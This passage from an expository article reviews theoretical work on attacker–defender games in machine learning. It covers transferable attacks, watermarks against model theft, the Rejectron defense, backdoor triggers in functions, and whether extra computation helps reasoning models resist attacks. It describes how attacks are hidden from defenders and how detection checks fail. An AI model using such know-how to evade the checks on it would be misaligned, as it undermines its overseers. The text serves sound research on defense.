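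The main theorem's attack doesn't satisfy the definition of a transferable attack, which requires s to be smaller than c, because it has s = 19/24 and c = 3/24. When p is close to 1 and the batch is long, that requirement is what makes the distance exceed the allowed advantage of s/2. The converse applies to reliable attacks, and the attacks that the main theorem guarantees needn't be reliable.

Even a reliable attack may not give a pseudorandom generator. A generator has to run on its own from a short random seed, but sampling an ordinary batch here requires drawing inputs from the task. For a task about photographs, the inputs come from cameras, and there may be no small circuit that produces them. Goldreich's result also concerns security against all efficient algorithms, which is stronger than security against circuits of one fixed size. Głuch and colleagues put "equivalent" in quotation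 marks when they relate transferable attacks to cryptography, but Turan's project page, *Watermarks, Adversarial Defenses & Transferable Attacks*, calls the result a "formal equivalence".

That description is too strong for the two theorems alone. One starts from fully homomorphic encryption, while the other yields at most a pseudorandom generator, a much weaker tool. The example with random strings shows that a generator is enough to build a task with an attack. The existence of such a task is then equivalent to the existence of a generator, provided that a small circuit can produce the task's data and the attack is reliable and works on all efficient Bobs. For attacks on natural data, which Głuch and colleagues expect to be rare for cryptographic reasons, the converse gives a weaker conclusion: anyone with access to the data could produce two kinds of batches that differ greatly but that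 no Bob could tell apart.

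## Simple tasks, the authors' forecast for defenses, and the reception

A transferable attack needs a task whose hard inputs Bob can't recognize. Głuch and colleagues also study simpler tasks, in which Bob knows a class of labeling rules that contains the correct one and has a small VC dimension d. They prove that these tasks have a defense that holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power. They also claim that one such task has a watermark, but the printed proof seems to contain a serious error.

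### Checking queries against other rules that fit the data

For the defense, Bob draws N labeled samples, picks from the class a rule f that fits all of them, and sends f to Alice. She replies with N queries. Bob then runs Rejectron, an algorithm that Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser introduced in 2020. Rejectron searches the class for another rule that agrees with f on the training samples but disagrees with it on many of the queries. If it finds one, it rejects the queries on which the two disagree and searches again with the rest. It stops when it finds no such rule. Bob raises the alarm if Rejectron rejected more than 2ε/3 of the batch.

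This works because the correct rule is in the class and agrees with f on every training sample. If f were wrong on many of the remaining queries, the correct rule would meet Rejectron's search criterion, and the search would continue. When the search stops, the queries that Rejectron kept and f gets wrong make up at most ε/2 of the batch. If Bob raises no alarm, f therefore errs on at most 2ε/3 + ε/2 = 7ε/6 of the batch, far below the 7ε that the definition allows.

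False alarms are rare, because a rule that agrees with f on N random samples agrees with it on nearly all ordinary inputs. Rejectron rejects at most ε/2 of an ordinary batch. The bound on errors holds with probability at least 1 − ε for all possible batches at once, so studying f or having more computing power doesn't help Alice.

On the unencrypted circle task, for example, Rejectron rejects queries in the gap between the nearest positive and negative samples, and f correctly labels queries outside the gap. Alice therefore can't gain by sending points near the boundary, although she does gain when encryption hides them.

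The defense in the proof uses N = d·log²(d)/ε³ labeled samples, which is about 110 million for d = 10 and ε = 1%, while thousands are enough to train an ordinary classifier. Alice's batch has to be just as long. But the resources the defense needs don't depend on the attacker, so the rule that defending against computing power T takes about T² doesn't apply here.

The proof also assumes that a small circuit can find the rule in the class that best fits any given data, though this assumption appears only in the last sentence. The task built from a pseudorandom generator shows that the result fails without it. The class there contains a single rule, so its VC dimension is 0, yet no efficient Bob has a defense. He knows what the correct rule is but can't compute it, because that would let him distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings.

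The assumption is also stronger than efficient learnability. To train f, Bob only has to fit data that some rule in the class fits perfectly, but to run Rejectron he has to find a rule that contradicts f on as many queries as possible, and usually no rule contradicts it on all of them. For linear classifiers with many input features, training is easy but the search is NP-hard, so researchers expect no efficient algorithm to solve it in general. Głuch and colleagues wrote in the first version that efficient learnability implies an efficient defense, but their proof does not show this.

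### A similar result from a different game

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu also connected defense to learnability in 2024. In their game, an attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the trigger, and almost the same everywhere else. The defender receives a function and an input, and must say whether the input is a trigger. If computing power is unlimited, a class of functions is defendable exactly when its VC dimension is bounded. If computing power is limited, every efficiently learnable class has an efficient defense, but under cryptographic assumptions the class of polynomial-size circuits does not.

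Their attacker chooses the distribution of inputs but has to accept a trigger drawn from it at random. The defender can therefore label fresh samples with the suspect function, train his own classifier on them, and compare the two on the input he received. His classifier is probably right on a random input, so a disagreement suggests a backdoor. In the games of Głuch and colleagues, the task fixes the distribution and Alice chooses the queries. She can look for inputs on which a freshly trained classifier is wrong, which makes the comparison useless.

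Neither result implies the other. A defense against random triggers can fail against chosen ones. The Rejectron defense handles chosen queries for any distribution, but Bob trains the model himself and judges only long batches, so a single trigger among 110 million queries would never lead him to flag an attack.

### A watermark that seems to accuse the innocent

The watermark example has 100d² equally likely inputs. Exactly d of them are positive, and the learner doesn't know which. Alice draws samples until she knows some positives, picks q of these as triggers, and trains f to label them negative. When she tests a suspect, she sends the triggers half the time and an ordinary batch the other half.

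If d = 10⁶ and ε = 0.1, there are 10¹⁴ inputs, and one in 100 million is positive. The proof doesn't specify the constants, but if Alice wants 100 triggers, she could draw 2 × 10¹⁰ samples, which would contain about 200 positives. A thief has at most d/100 = 10,000 gates, so he has almost certainly never seen any of her triggers. He can't tell them from any other 100 inputs, and f labels them negative, like nearly all inputs. If he always answers "negative", he passes on the ordinary batches and fails on the triggers, and always answering "positive" does the reverse. Whatever he does, he passes about half the time. In the formal statement, his chance of passing can be as high as 56%.

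The test fails uniqueness, the requirement that someone who trains an independent model can pass it. According to the proof, a fresh learner with about as many samples as Alice passes with probability at least 98%. But such a learner has seen only about 200 of the million positives, or 0.02%, and the chance that he has seen any of Alice's 100 triggers is about 2%. To pass, he may get at most 20 of the 100 wrong, and like the thief, he can't tell whether a batch consists of positives or of ordinary inputs. So he passes about 51% of the time at best, and the test can't distinguish an honest competitor from a thief.

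The proof wrongly treats the triggers as a random set of inputs, on which a classifier with low error should do well. They are random only if one averages over all possible labeling rules. Once the rule is fixed, every trigger is positive, and a classifier can be wrong on every positive input and still have an error of one in 100 million. This criticism is based on a reading of the printed argument. The revised text of January 2026 still contains the step.

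A repair looks possible if Alice and the fresh learner get much larger budgets. With 3 × 10¹⁴ samples, 15,000 times as many as before, the learner would see about 95% of all inputs and get only about 5 of the 100 triggers wrong, while a thief with 10,000 gates would still fail. Alice's size would have to grow roughly as d² instead of d/ε.

Even then, the thief would have little reason to steal the model, since always answering "negative" is almost perfectly accurate and requires no learning. The thief could do this even if it is, as Głuch and colleagues remark, too small to learn a good classifier.

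Without the repair, the same queries form a transferable attack. About half the time, a Bob of Alice's size gets too many of them wrong, and his advantage in telling her batches from ordinary ones is at most about two percentage points. The attack works because Bob hasn't seen enough positive examples, and it uses no encryption.

### How one task can have both a watermark and a defense

The class in this example also has a defense against every attacker. This is compatible with the watermark because the two guarantees assume different limits on Bob. The watermark only has to work against a thief with d/100 gates, while the defender may use any number of gates polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. A Bob with the defender's resources could answer or recognize the queries that defeat the thief.

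The length of the batch also matters, because Alice can hide 100 positives in a short one. For d = 10⁶ and ε = 0.1, the defense uses about 4 × 10¹¹ samples and a batch of as many queries. Bob's f and the correct rule each label a million inputs positive, so they disagree on at most two million. To make f err on more than 70% of the batch, Alice would have to repeat these inputs more than 100,000 times each on average, and Bob would notice.

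### The forecast

The first version of the paper ended with a forecast that for classification tasks in safety-critical settings, a defense "will exist in the future". Głuch and colleagues called this a "contrarian belief", given years of research on adversarial robustness, and offered three grounds for it:

- The main theorem guarantees at least one of the three schemes.
- Where security is critical, a watermark should hold against thieves almost as strong as the owner. They expected that a watermark of this strength would also yield a cryptographic tool, as a transferable attack does, but they hadn't proved it.
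- Transferable attacks imply cryptography, which they suspected is rare in practical tasks.

Together these make an argument by elimination. If natural tasks contain no cryptography, they have neither strong watermarks nor attacks, which leaves only a defense. The final version of the paper no longer contains the forecast.

The elimination has gaps. The main theorem guarantees watermarks only against thieves much smaller than the owner, and a task could have such a watermark without containing any cryptography. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss have since closed this gap by showing that the watermark isn't needed as a separate option, but their result allows the attacker quadratically more computing power than the defender. The proof that attacks yield cryptography requires an attacker no larger than the defender, because a much larger attacker can fool a small defender without cryptography.

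The task with rare positives is also a problem for the third ground, because Alice and Bob have equal budgets there. Its inputs have no structure, so knowing one positive gives no information about the next. X-rays of a rare disease, however, resemble each other, so a learner can generalize from a few. How well the forecast holds for a real task may therefore depend on how much its rare cases have in common, which the argument from cryptography doesn't cover.

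Experiments have given the forecast little support. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss cite tests by Croce and colleagues (2022) of defenses that do extra computation on each input they receive. Against attacks designed for them, none of these defenses did better than a fixed model, and all of them made the classifier slower. They also cite Tramèr's result from the same year that, if computation time is ignored, detecting slightly altered inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Letting Bob raise an alarm instead of answering may therefore help him less than it seems.

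Neither finding refutes the forecast. Both concern small alterations of natural inputs, while the forecast is about defenses against arbitrary queries, which Tramèr's reduction doesn't cover. A defense could also exist without anyone having found it.

### What later work did with the games

Głuch, who also publishes as Greg Gluch, has done most of the later work that treats attack and defense as a game between bounded players. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) applies this approach to defenses that act after a query arrives. In October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss rewrote that paper under a new title and added the theorem that omits the watermark.

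The rewrite also changes the main proof. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss have Alice send only an input, without the model that made a watermark possible in the original game. Bob's payoff is the probability that he labels the input correctly plus his advantage in telling it apart from ordinary data. If the payoff at equilibrium is low, Alice has a transferable attack. If it is high, Bob publishes a model f and keeps his equilibrium strategy as a test. He tosses a private coin to decide whether to flag an input when the strategy flags it or when the strategy's label differs from f's.

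### Why generative tasks are different

Like the original defense, the last of these checks relies on each input having a single correct label. Two good summaries of the same article usually differ, so the check would constantly raise false alarms for a generative model.

Bob could check answers if he had a judge that scores their quality. In classification this would be pointless, because Bob could find the right label by checking both. In generation, checking an answer and producing one can be separate problems. Głuch and colleagues point out that Zhang and colleagues (2023) used such a judge to prove that an attacker can remove any strong watermark from generated content. Zhang and colleagues' attack assumes that judging quality is easy, whereas in the encrypted circle task checking is the hard part. Głuch and colleagues suggest studying a watermark game in which Bob has a judge, but prove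 nothing about it.

Gluch and Goldwasser proved that for some generative tasks, detecting an attack is strictly harder than mitigating it by spending extra computation to answer the query correctly. One of their tasks is built on a long computation in which each step depends on the previous result, so parallel processors can't shorten it much. As Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss describe the task, an input is the state of this computation after some number of steps ℓ, with a short proof that the state is genuine. A correct answer is any state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof. Half the inputs are encrypted. Ordinary inputs come from the first few steps, so a model can answer them from a handful of stored states.

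Suppose Bob spends S steps on training and publishes a model. Alice gives the model an early state and feeds each answer back as the next input. About 2√S correct answers would take her past step S, further than Bob could have computed in training, so roughly speaking, the model has to fail somewhere along the way. For S = 10¹², she needs about two million calls to the model. She then encrypts the state on which it failed and sends it to Bob. He can't see how far along the encrypted state is, so he can't tell it from an ordinary query.

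He can still answer it by continuing the computation from the state Alice sent for about √S steps, under encryption where necessary. With S = 10¹² this is a million steps, a millionth of what he used for training. Alice can't send him a state much beyond step S unless she exceeds her compute limit, so about √S steps are always enough.

He can't use this ability to detect attacks, because his answer and the published model's may differ even when both are valid. In a classification task, the coin-toss construction above would turn his mitigation method into a defense that detects attacks.

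This also explains how a generative task can have neither a transferable attack nor a defense when the gap in computing power is slightly less than quadratic. Alice can't fool every Bob, because a Bob who continues the computation answers correctly. But any model Bob publishes in advance has a failure that she can find and hide.

A second task uses data instead of computing time. It replaces the steps with digital signatures, which Bob can get only from samples. After training on K samples, he needs roughly √K more samples to answer a hard query.

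Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss relate these results to experiments with reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that more computation during reasoning made these models more robust to many kinds of attack, though not, for example, when the attacker could get the model to reason less. McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that the extra computation helps mainly when training has already made the model robust to similar inputs. In the mathematical construction, extra computation helps for a different reason. Bob's computation on the query doesn't use the trained model. The proof therefore shows that computation done after a query arrives can be valuable, but it doesn't explain why longer reasoning would make a language model safer.
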